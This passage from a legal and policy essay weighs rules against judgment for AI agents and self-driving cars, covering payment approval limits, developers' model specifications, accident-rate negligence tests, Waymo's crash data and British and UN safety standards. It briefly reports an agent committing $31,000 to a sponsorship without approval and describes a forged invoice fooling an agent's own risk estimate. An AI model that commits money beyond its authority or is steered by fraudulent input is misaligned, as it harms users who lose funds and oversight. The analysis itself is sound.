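which has the same form as the Hand formula. If one payment in 100 is a mistake, and a mistake always loses the whole sum, the two sides are equal at exactly $200. So the limit is right for an average payment. The trouble is that real payments differ in how likely they are to be mistakes and in how much of the money the user could get back. The figures here are invented.

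| Payment | Chance of a mistake | Loss if mistaken | Expected loss | Worth asking? | Effect of the $200 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular supplier's monthly invoice, $900 | 1 in 2,000 | $900 | $0.45 | No | Wrongly stops it |
| Hotel room, $600, cancellable for $15 | 1 in 20 | $15 | $0.75 | No | Wrongly stops it |
| Event sponsorship, $31,000 | 1 in 2 | $31,000 | $15,500 | Yes | Rightly stops it |
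| Paper from the usual shop, $40 | 1 in 100 | $40 | $0.40 | No | Rightly lets it through |
| Deposit to an unknown seller, $150 | 1 in 20 | $150 | $7.50 | Yes | Wrongly lets it through |
| $10 trial that commits the user to pay $590 more | 1 in 10 | $600 | $60 | Yes | Wrongly lets it through |

Failing to ask costs the user more here than asking unnecessarily. The unnecessary questions about the invoice and the hotel cost $2.80 in total, after subtracting the small losses they prevent, while failing to ask about the deposit and the trial costs $63.50. If the agent asked about everything from $10 up, it would ask about both the deposit and the trial, but it would also ask about the paper, at a net cost of $1.60 each time. A user who makes 40 purchases like the paper for every such deposit and trial would be better off with the original limit.

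A more complicated rule does better than either. The agent could pay without asking when it has paid the same sum to the same supplier before, or when the user could get nearly all the money back. It could always ask before committing the user to further payments, and otherwise ask about anything over $40 that goes to someone new. This rule sorts all six payments correctly. It would justify a lot of drafting time, because a million users each answering one needless question a month about a regular invoice would waste about $1.55 million a month.

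Then someone emails that the regular supplier has changed its bank account. The name and amount are the same as last month, so the rule allows the $900 payment. A careful bookkeeper would have phoned the supplier first. The developer can add a clause about changed accounts, but will probably think of it only after somebody has lost the money.

An agent that estimated the risk for itself might notice the changed account. But its estimate comes from the system the fraudster is trying to fool. If a forged invoice for $5,000 is convincing enough for the agent to put the chance of a mistake at one in 10,000, it will calculate an expected loss of 50 cents and pay without asking. The crude $200 limit would have stopped that payment, because it applies however convincing the invoice is.

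This is a good reason to use both a rule and judgment. The user could set a cap that the payment software enforces, and let the agent decide when to ask about payments below it. The cap should cover the total paid over a period, because a fraudster could get around a per-payment cap by sending several smaller invoices.

### What developers tell their models

The leading developers have also ended up with a mixture, though they weight it differently.

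OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) told its assistant to consider which actions depended on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. The company revised the document on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, and so need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address.

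The revised Spec has five headings: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Some of this resembles negligence law. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences, and acting with care includes following relevant social and professional norms. In negligence cases, courts also ask what harm was foreseeable and treat custom as evidence.

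Much of OpenAI's Model Spec still works by ranking instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. "Root-level" principles come first, and no user or developer can override them. A user can set aside a "user-level" principle by saying so. Guidelines are weaker defaults that can give way to context even if nobody mentions them. Mowshowitz still reads the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution.

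He regrets that OpenAI moved its instruction to control and communicate side effects from root level to user level, which means a user can now switch it off. He mentions that this may change little in practice, given what users could already do. But it shows how the Spec differs from tort law. In negligence, a user cannot waive the care owed to a stranger. The Spec instead protects strangers through its firm limits and its general aim of minimising harm.

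The Spec is stricter about guessing what the user would want. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that he could regret it. But OpenAI tells the model not to treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision he has already made. By the same reasoning, a purchasing agent doesn't have approval for a sponsorship just because it is sure its user would approve. The new text also bars models from getting around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task.

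Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. That is a serious weakness in a document that relies on judgment. Courts have worked out much of what reasonable care means by deciding difficult cases and explaining the results, but a model has only the examples and training that its developer supplies. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully follow the revised Spec and says it is exploring new ways to train them, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

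The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution leans further towards judgment. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to talk a model out of. It still generally prefers judgment, partly because a model trained to follow a narrow rule even where the rule helps nobody may draw a broader lesson about itself. In Anthropic's example, if Claude were taught to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even when this doesn't help, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Legislators have less reason to worry about this, because obeying a pointless traffic rule rarely makes a driver a worse person.

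The constitution gives agents that work alone for long periods no fixed spending limit or list of actions that need approval. It says that waiting for a human wastes time, and encourages Claude to keep working where it can, for example by making choices that people can reverse later. But it also says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. This is close to the calculation in the payment example, except that Claude has to estimate the numbers itself.

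Both companies keep some absolute prohibitions. Neither allows its models to help make biological or nuclear weapons, or to produce sexual material involving children, whatever a user instructs. Mowshowitz found these "red lines" unchanged in OpenAI's revision. Anthropic's list also covers attacks on critical infrastructure and serious attempts to undermine the company's oversight of its models. Anthropic reserves fixed rules for situations where mistakes would be extremely harmful, the model's judgment may not be robust, or people would have a strong incentive to manipulate it. The forged invoice case meets at least the last two conditions.

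These prohibitions avoid the main defect of Holmes's rule, which required drivers to take an action that could put them in front of a train. The constitution's limits only forbid actions, so Claude can always comply with all of them by declining, though refusing may still let someone down. Agents that control moving machinery have no equally safe option, because stopping can itself be dangerous, as when a vehicle stops on a railway track.

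### Teaching a model to be reasonable

If developers rely on a model's judgment, they need a way to find out whether it is good. Rane proposes using the law's reasonable person as the target. Researchers would study what people regard as reasonable behaviour, train models towards it, and look for situations where models depart from it.

Rane complains that existing tests count mistakes with little regard for what kind they are. Intelligence and reasonableness are different qualities in people, and a model might rarely make errors but still make ones that no sensible person would expect or know how to guard against. For example, a purchasing agent that orders the wrong size of envelope once a week may be easier to live with than one that buys a boat once a year.

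The cases Rane collects would make good tests for agents. In *Leonard v. Pepsico*, a teenager sued for a Harrier jet that a television advertisement had jokingly offered in exchange for reward points, and the courts held that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously. An agent that interprets offers too literally might try to claim the jet. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), two parties agreed on a cargo of cotton from a ship called *Peerless*, but each meant a different ship of that name, and the court would not enforce the contract. An overconfident agent might pick one of the ships without mentioning that there were two.

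Rane doubts that a small set of scores could capture reasonableness, and does not offer a finished test. Courts have resisted putting numbers on similar standards. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), a trial judge told jurors that proof beyond reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of ten, and the Nevada Supreme Court reversed because it regarded reasonable doubt as inherently qualitative. Ideas of what is reasonable also vary from place to place. Rane gives the example of an American system that scans drone footage of African wildlife parks for poachers. It could easily mistake a farmer who shoots a predator to protect his livestock for a poacher. And in some work, such as playing Go or predicting protein shapes, a model's whole value may lie in doing what a reasonable person would never have thought of.

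The need to measure reasonable care can also lead people to choose the wrong standard. In *The Reasonableness Machine*, Sheppard (2021) considers what would happen if a computer replaced jurors in deciding whether someone had been careless. Scholars disagree about whether the reasonable person test refers to average conduct, a comparison of costs and benefits, social conventions or morality. Sheppard expects people who want to automate the test to favor the readings that are easiest to put into code, such as average conduct, even though few lawyers accept them. Developers who train agents will face a similar temptation. Average conduct is a poor target because, as Rane points out, the average driver occasionally texts at the wheel, which a reasonable person would not do.

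Sheppard thought that better technology would eventually make the mainstream readings practical as well. Language models may already have done some of this. In *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025), law professor Yonathan Arbel used randomised experiments to compare models' judgments with people's across several areas of law. The models produced more than 10,000 simulated judgments. Some models matched people's overall answers and also responded similarly to changes in the facts. In the negligence experiments, both people and models gave more weight to social cues, such as how others behave, than to whether a precaution was worth its cost.

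That result suggests that a model can learn what ordinary people consider careless without anyone writing it down as rules. But a model that imitates lay opinion may also overlook what ordinary people overlook. The tug owners whom Hand held liable would have looked fairly normal to such a model. Arbel's experiments also tested only how models judge cases described to them, and whoever writes a description has already picked out the facts that matter. An agent paying invoices has to notice for itself that the account number has changed, and then act on it.

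### Turning the standard back into rules

Yao avoids asking whether an agent's judgment was good. Under the "Reasonable Agent" standard that Yao proposes, a developer takes reasonable care by building four safeguards into the agent:

- **Confirmation gates.** Before any high-risk action, the agent must describe what it plans to do and get the user's approval. Actions are high-risk if they are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant money or have legal consequences.
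- **Stated uncertainty.** When someone might rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, it must show its sources and how confident it is.
- **Checks against the user's goal.** The agent must periodically verify that it is still doing what the user asked. The developer might make permissions expire, limit the number of actions between checks, or have a separate system review the work.
- **Tamper-evident logs.** The company that controls the recording must keep the instructions, actions and approvals in a form that nobody can quietly alter.

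An approval gate would have caught the Davos sponsorship, because the agent would have had to describe the $31,000 commitment and wait for its user to wake up. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already have gates of a kind, which may require them to ask before running commands or using the network. Yao points out that these gates respond to technical risk. Publishing an accusation takes no more technical privilege than publishing a recipe, so a gate that checks only permissions may treat them alike. A single approval during set-up also provides little protection when an agent runs for weeks.

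Users can turn off many of these questions by choosing an autonomous mode. Yao would let that choice reduce the user's claim for compensation if the user understood the specific risk. The choice would not excuse the developer when the agent defames someone else, because a user who lets an agent send replies on its own has not authorised it to invent facts about a stranger.

Yao's main argument for the four requirements is that a court can check them. Judges and jurors may struggle to say whether a model's output was reasonable, but they can examine the code, the interface and the logs to find out whether a gate existed. Kaplow attributes this advantage to rules, and developers would benefit too, because they could read the requirements before they built anything.

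A developer could, however, install all four safeguards and still end up with a careless agent. Yao concedes that users may get used to confirmation gates and approve whatever appears, and calls for experiments to test this. In the payment example, if the user catches nine mistakes in ten, a question about the $150 deposit prevents an expected loss of $6.75, which is well worth the $2 it costs to ask. After months of needless requests to approve the same supplier's invoices, he may catch only one mistake in five. The same question then prevents an expected loss of only $1.50 and is no longer worth asking.

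So a court would have to consider both whether a gate existed and how well it worked. It would also have to interpret the list, because Yao asks for "proportionate" checks and for gates on "financially material" payments. A $150 deposit might be material to a student but not to a bank.

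## Can accident rates show whether an AI was negligent?

A court could avoid much of the argument about safeguards and judgment by counting how often an agent hurts people. Injury records show little about how carefully most humans drive, because a driver may go decades without injuring anyone. But the cars in a robotaxi fleet share the same driving software and together may cover hundreds of millions of miles.

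### Two ways to use a rate

Abbott would use the accident rate only to let suppliers avoid strict liability if their machines are safer on average than people. Once machines are safer than people and practical to use instead, he also wants courts to judge human drivers by what a computer would have done. A driver who hit a child would be negligent if a computer would have stopped in time, even if the driver had tried his best. Abbott points out that the law already holds people with poor abilities to a standard they may be unable to meet. In *Roberts v. Ring* (1919), a Minnesota court held a 77-year-old man with bad sight and hearing liable for running over a seven-year-old boy, because a reasonable driver could have stopped. Abbott would still allow people to drive, but they would bear the legal risk. Courts would also judge machines against other machines, though he expects machines to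 cause very little harm by then.

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) would judge negligence by injury rate alone. He calls an algorithm negligent if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for all people and AIs that do the same kind of thing. He thinks comparing AI only with people would set too low a standard, because AI can and should do better than people at many tasks. Comparing it only with other AIs is often impossible because there are too few of them.

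Suppose a driverless car with an excellent record runs a red light and kills a pedestrian. Abbott would make the manufacturer pay because a person who did that would be careless, but Diamantis would not. When Corporate Crime Reporter asked him in *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI* whether a company would owe nothing even after its car malfunctioned and killed someone, he said yes, as long as the AI caused fewer accidents than the baseline.

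### Working out the combined rate

In this invented example, people and two AI systems drive a combined billion miles, first when AI is rare and then when it is common. How well each of them drives does not change.

| Driver | Injury crashes per million miles | Early miles | Early crashes | Later miles | Later crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3 | 900 million | 2,700 | 100 million | 300 |
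| System A | 1 | 80 million | 80 | 720 million | 720 |
| System B | 2.5 | 20 million | 50 | 180 million | 450 |
| Everyone | | 1,000 million | 2,830 | 1,000 million | 1,470 |

The combined rate is total crashes divided by total miles. In the early years it is 2.83 per million miles, so B passes with a rate of 2.5. In the later years it is 1.47, and B fails. B's developer pays for none of B's 50 crashes in the early years and for all 450 in the later years.

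Diamantis considers this a strength because the standard for AI gets stricter as algorithms improve and spread. But B's developer would find it hard to meet. B's own crashes are part of the combined rate, so that rate falls as B improves, and B would have to lower its own rate to about 1.24 to pass.

Diamantis also says his test encourages firms to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and only those. Whether it does depends on what replaces a system that fails the test. If B's developer withdraws it and A takes over its 180 million miles, there will be 270 fewer injury crashes. If B's passengers go back to driving themselves, there will be 90 more.

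The test also gives odd results when there are few competitors. If B were the only AI on the road, the combined rate would lie between B's rate and the human one, so B would pass if it were only slightly safer than people, even if it drove 99% of the miles. If people stopped driving, at least one AI would nearly always fail. With A at 0.10 crashes per million miles and B at 0.11, B would count as negligent in every accident it caused, although it would be about 27 times safer than the human drivers in the table.

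### Finding comparable driving

The table treats every mile as equally dangerous. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a new car with the latest safety features driving in good weather on empty city streets. A company might compare it with the average human driver, whose car is 12 years old and who also drives in snow, at twilight and on dangerous back roads. Some of the drivers in that average are drunk. The effect of these differences can be as large as the safety improvement the company hopes to show. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest.

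Crash rates also vary by city. Waymo, the robotaxi company, estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where it operates, and 1.95 in Phoenix. Compared with local human drivers, System B would look very safe in San Francisco and dangerous in Phoenix.

A company could also improve its rate by choosing easy roads. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, warn about "low value" miles on empty roads, where no traffic tests the software. Suppose that in the later years B's developer added 250 million miles on quiet roads at night, with one injury crash every 10 million miles. B's rate would fall to 1.10, below a combined rate of 1.20, and B would pass without driving any more safely in the city.

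Part of a driverless car's advantage may also come from the car itself. If every AI-driven car has automatic emergency braking and most older cars do not, the AI could drive worse than a person in the same car and still crash less often than average. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". They cite a 2023 analysis in which Goodall estimated that early adopters of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off.

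Courts would also have to count crashes the same way for AI and human drivers. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. According to Waymo, the United States had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. An AI company divides its vehicles' crashes by the miles they drove, so it should compare its rate with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make an AI that drove exactly as well as people look more than 70% worse.

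The mile is an obvious unit for measuring accident rates in driving, but the right unit is much less clear for an AI agent that both books flights and writes code.

### How many miles it takes

Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that they are the hardest harm to compare. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, prove a short lemma about this. Suppose a car has a small chance p of a fatal accident in each hour of driving, and it drives for 1/p hours, long enough to expect one. If the hours are independent, its chance of having no fatal accident at all is

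(1 − p)^(1/p) ≥ e^(−2) ≈ 0.135

The inequality follows because 1 − x is at least e^(−2x) when x is small. For very rare accidents, the chance is close to 37%. So a car as deadly as a human driver has a better than one in three chance of finishing this test with a clean record, in which case the test could not distinguish it from a car that never kills anyone.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, or per 30 million miles at 30 miles an hour. A company that wanted to show its car was a thousand times safer would need more than 30 billion miles of driving. Koopman and Widen use a lower American rate of about one death per 74 million miles. To be 95% confident of beating that rate, a company would need about 220 million miles without a death. At the British rate of one death per 192 million miles, it would need about 575 million.

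The lemma is less of an obstacle for injuries, which are far more common, but a small fleet's record may still be inconclusive. In the early years, B had 50 injury crashes in 20 million miles, or 2.5 per million. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles, and the combined rate of 2.83 is well inside that range. B would still pass in a civil court, which only has to decide what is more likely than not, but most statisticians would want more evidence. By the later years, B has had 450 crashes, and luck could not plausibly explain why its rate is so far above 1.47.

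### New software and old records

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a developer that changes one line of its planning code has to start counting miles again, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new fault. Waymo instead pools the miles from all its software releases, explaining that recent driving makes up a growing share of the total and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics.

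Restarting the safety record with every release seems too strict, since most of what a developer learned about the old version will still be true of the new one. But one particular release injures each victim, and the pooled record mostly shows how other releases drove. Suppose a new release covers 10 million miles and has seven injury crashes, which is about Waymo's average rate. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 38, so the release is clearly safer than they are. But a release 50% more dangerous than Waymo's average would average about ten crashes over that distance, and could easily have had seven by luck.

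Koopman and Widen worry more about faults that affect a whole fleet at once. A defective update, or a power cut that puts out a city's traffic lights, could cause many serious crashes before anyone fixed the problem. Human drivers are unlikely to fail together. Forecasts that assume accidents are independent, as the lemma does, will miss this danger.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's comparison covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

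| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reduction was greatest at junctions, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an estimated 404 for human drivers. It was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an estimated 169.

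Waymo has dealt with several of the problems above. It took its own crashes from reports that federal regulators require, and published the data so others can check the results. It took the human figures from police reports and traffic data for the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also corrected for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, its cars would still have had roughly 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. To address the advantage of newer cars, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from recent model years.

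The human benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a good comparison. It does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. At the average American death rate, there would have been fewer than four deaths in 271 million miles.

The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody has good figures for how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Including them makes sense for measuring whether Waymo has made the roads safer. But a reasonable driver is sober, so beating this average doesn't prove reasonable care. Regulators in Britain and at the United Nations compare automated vehicles with a careful and competent driver. Waymo says its comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

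Counting crashes regardless of fault makes sense, even though negligence is about fault. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that brake for no visible reason, so people rear-end them twice as often as they rear-end human drivers. The driver behind is blamed every time, but the robotaxis still make the road more dangerous. Koopman and Widen want companies to show that their vehicles do better than human drivers both in crashes they cause and in crashes overall.

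### Risk to particular people

An average accident rate can fall while some people face more danger. In one of Koopman and Widen's examples, automated vehicles halve road deaths, but everyone the vehicles kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. Koopman and Widen doubt the public would accept this, and think automated vehicles should shift as little risk as possible onto any group, especially a vulnerable one.

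Waymo's figures show no such shift towards three vulnerable groups. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. But there is no separate figure for road workers, whom Koopman and Widen also count as vulnerable.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Around the same time, another car appeared to try to get past a highway patrol operation that was holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesman called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered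 construction zones with people working in them. The department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. It will lift the ban when Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The ban is consistent with Waymo's statistics, which compare driving on ordinary streets. The company says that no collisions or injuries resulted, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), so even a freeway crash rate would not have included these incidents. In giving reasons for the ban, the spokesman did not mention how often human drivers make the same mistake. The department acted before anyone was hurt, because the cars kept doing something obviously dangerous. A court could not have used Diamantis's test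 at that point, because there were no injuries to count.

### Can a good average excuse a bad act?

Courts do not excuse a person's negligence because of a good overall record. Koopman and Widen note that saving a thousand lives does not entitle someone to kill one person. Likewise, 40 years of perfect driving is no defence for a driver who gets drunk, runs a red light and causes a crash. Koopman and Widen would hold a computer driver to the same standard as a person and make its manufacturer responsible. They think that, after an ordinary accident, suing over how the car drove would be quicker and cheaper than proving that its design was defective.

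Diamantis cares more about the total number of injuries. If liability keeps a safer system off the road, more people get hurt. He also fears that harsh liability would slow innovation and give other countries an advantage. These are good reasons to worry about strict liability, but they give less support to excusing careless acts. Suppose one in four of System A's injury crashes involves something that would be careless in a person, and each of those crashes costs $200,000 in compensation. A's developer would pay five cents a mile. If the same share of human crashes were careless, human drivers would pay 15 cents a mile. The safer system would already pay less, so it does not need an exemption as well.

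Negligence law has never required that the defendant could have done better. The court in *Vaughan v. Menlove* held the owner of the hay rick to a standard of prudence whether or not he could meet it. Human drivers all have lapses, and they pay for the harm even if they have fewer lapses than most. This answers a possible defense of Diamantis, that it makes no sense to blame a machine for a single mistake. On that view, a person who runs a red light could have paid more attention, whereas software does what its design and training lead it to do, and any design will sometimes fail.

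A system can also compare well with the average even though its developer left out a cheap precaution. Suppose a $1 million improvement to System A's maps would prevent ten injury crashes costing $200,000 each. Under the Hand formula, the developer is careless if it does not make the improvement, but A would easily pass Diamantis's test without it. His baseline is much like a numerical measure of trade custom, and in *The T.J. Hooper* Hand refused to let custom set the standard. The baseline falls as other systems improve, but that is little help to people injured before then.

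The opposite problem arises for a system with a poor average. In the later years, B might brake hard for a child who runs into the road, and a passenger might break her wrist. A careful driver would have braked too, but Diamantis would still make B's developer pay because B crashes too often in general.

Accident rates are better evidence about the developer's care than about any single act. A low rate helps show that it was reasonable to put the system on the road, while a series of similar incidents shows that the developer knew about a particular danger. If one of Waymo's cars had hit a road worker in November, the 82% figure would have helped the company defend its decision to run a robotaxi service, but it would not have helped much to explain why the cars were still driving into construction zones six months after the incidents in May.

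## How do regulators test a machine against a careful human driver?

Waymo's crash figures compare its cars with everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers. British law sets a stricter standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally, and ministers must publish a statement of safety principles to guide that decision. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for Britain's roads to be safer with them than without them.

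The "careful and competent" standard comes from the law on human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) calls it the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely. Driving below that standard is the offence of careless driving.

### Three possible benchmarks

Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission spent four years reviewing the law on automated vehicles. They asked the public and the industry to choose between three benchmarks and received 89 responses.

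| An automated vehicle should be | Responses in favour | An argument its supporters gave |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful driver | 22 | The public will not accept less |
| As safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault | 5 | It is easier to measure |
| Safer than the average driver | 24 | A stricter test would delay vehicles that save lives |

The other 38 wanted a variation or something else. Cycling UK, for example, said that an automated vehicle should never do anything that a learner would lose points for in a driving test.

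Competent and careful drivers cause very few accidents, so the first benchmark is much stricter than the third. The Law Commissions also saw a moral difficulty with using the average driver as the benchmark, because that average includes criminally bad driving. Courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people between 2009 and 2018 for causing death or serious injury by driving. A machine that only had to match the average could occasionally crash as a drunk driver does, and the regulator would have to treat the crash as acceptable.

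The commissions left the choice of benchmark to ministers because they thought that how much risk the public should accept was a political question. But they insisted that the standard be measurable.

### Why the government did not ask for more

The Act allows ministers to require more than careful and competent driving. In June 2026 the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, proposed not to require more, for three main reasons: nobody had defined a higher standard, manufacturers would face demands beyond the international rules, and the safety benefits would be delayed as a result.

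The first reason is weak, because the consultation concedes that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either. The Law Commissions had collected several ways to define a higher bar, such as requiring a percentage improvement every five years or comparing automated vehicles with cars that have the best driver-assistance systems. The argument about delay is better, provided that the vehicles a higher bar would delay are safer than the human drivers they replace.

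The public may favour a higher standard. In *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, the consultancy DG Cities reports that 36.8% of respondents to its survey were willing to use an automated vehicle as safe as a competent and careful driver. The share rose to 56.5% for a vehicle that was slightly safer, and to about three in four for one that was much safer.

The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has no large self-driving fleet to supply the data, some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and crash statistics arrive after the government has to decide whether to let a vehicle on the road. These objections to a target are sound for authorisation but are weaker once thousands of vehicles are in service, when the Law Commissions expected a measurable standard to be most useful.

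### The ten draft principles

Instead of a number, the Department for Transport proposes ten principles based mostly on how good drivers behave. A self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to using the road
2. keep control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
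6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. suit the place where it operates

Under the tenth, if a company compares its vehicle with human drivers, the comparison must cover similar places and circumstances, and the drivers must sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. A comparison with all drivers, like Waymo's, would not meet these requirements without adjustment.

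Most items on the list are standards in the legal sense, so an official still has to decide what counts as, for example, adapting to the weather. The driving-test agency has adapted its examiners' framework to help with this. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. That is a bigger assumption for a machine than for a person. An examiner can tell a lot about a learner from a short drive because human abilities tend to go together, but a robotaxi may handle a busy junction well and then drive into a construction closure.

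The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, the deadline given in the government's press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The industry body ITS UK backed the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have published the outcome by early December. The minister, Lightwood, said in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the final principles would go to Parliament in 2027.

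### What people thought it meant

The government also funded six workshops for 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that the share of participants who called "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 37.9% in surveys before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. The sample was too small and too narrow to represent the country.

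Many participants found the phrase "careful and competent" vague at first. One person thought it described half of all drivers, while others thought it should mean the top 5%. The organisers then showed them a chart that ranked driving from dangerous, through average, to careful and competent. People accepted the benchmark when they understood that it was well above average. The researchers then recommended criteria that match "only the standard of the very best drivers".

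This is hard to reconcile with the law on careless driving, which expects all drivers to be careful and competent, including those who have just passed their test. The workshops therefore show clearer support for a demanding benchmark than for the one in the Act. If officials apply "careful and competent" as criminal courts do, some of the people who came to accept the phrase may feel that they agreed to something else.

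Participants mostly described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and leaving space, and seldom mentioned casualty figures. Some rural non-drivers wanted no deviation from the Highway Code, while rural drivers expected a vehicle to cross road markings when safety required it. When researchers asked what evidence they would trust most, about 41% chose independent certification or audits and 19% chose real-world safety results. Participants said they distrusted information directly from manufacturers.

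### The United Nations regulation

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation requires these systems to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, which matches the British benchmark of a "careful and competent" driver. A parallel text is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

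Regulation Number 185 cannot take effect before late January 2027. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

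The new rules mainly require a manufacturer to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer might claim that its car deals safely with cyclists at junctions, argue that its tests cover the kinds of encounter the car will have, and support this with results from simulations, test tracks and public roads. Officials can audit the company, question its simulations and demand more tests. The manufacturer must also record safety data and report problems after the vehicle goes on sale. Session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, show that drafts of the rules relied more on these processes than on pass-or-fail tests.

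*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, found that the draft of the parallel text set duties but no numerical thresholds. For instance, the system must not cause a collision and must try to reduce the severity of one it can't avoid. This flexibility is useful because no regulator could write a test for every street, but it lets the company being judged help decide the standard. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the careful driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and officials would not presume that one approach is better than another.

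Much then depends on how well officials can challenge a safety case. In September 2026, British officials pointed out that the regulation lacked provisions for assessing some of its requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The next month, Japan noted that some new systems use a single AI model for everything from seeing the road to deciding what to do, which makes it harder to explain why a car behaved as it did.

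### A careful driver in numbers

An older rule, UN Regulation 157, sets a more exact benchmark. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and requires them to avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could prevent. An appendix models that driver to separate preventable collisions from the rest.

In the model, a cut-in is dangerous if the automated car would hit the other car within two seconds. The modelled driver starts braking 0.75 seconds after recognising the danger and takes another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking, at about 7.6 metres per second squared. The table applies those figures to three invented cases in which the driver recognises the danger exactly two seconds before impact and the other car keeps a steady speed. The closing speed is how much faster the automated car is going than the car ahead.

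| Closing speed | Gap when the driver recognises the danger | Gap when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 17.9 m | 11.2 m | Avoids the car by 3.3 m |
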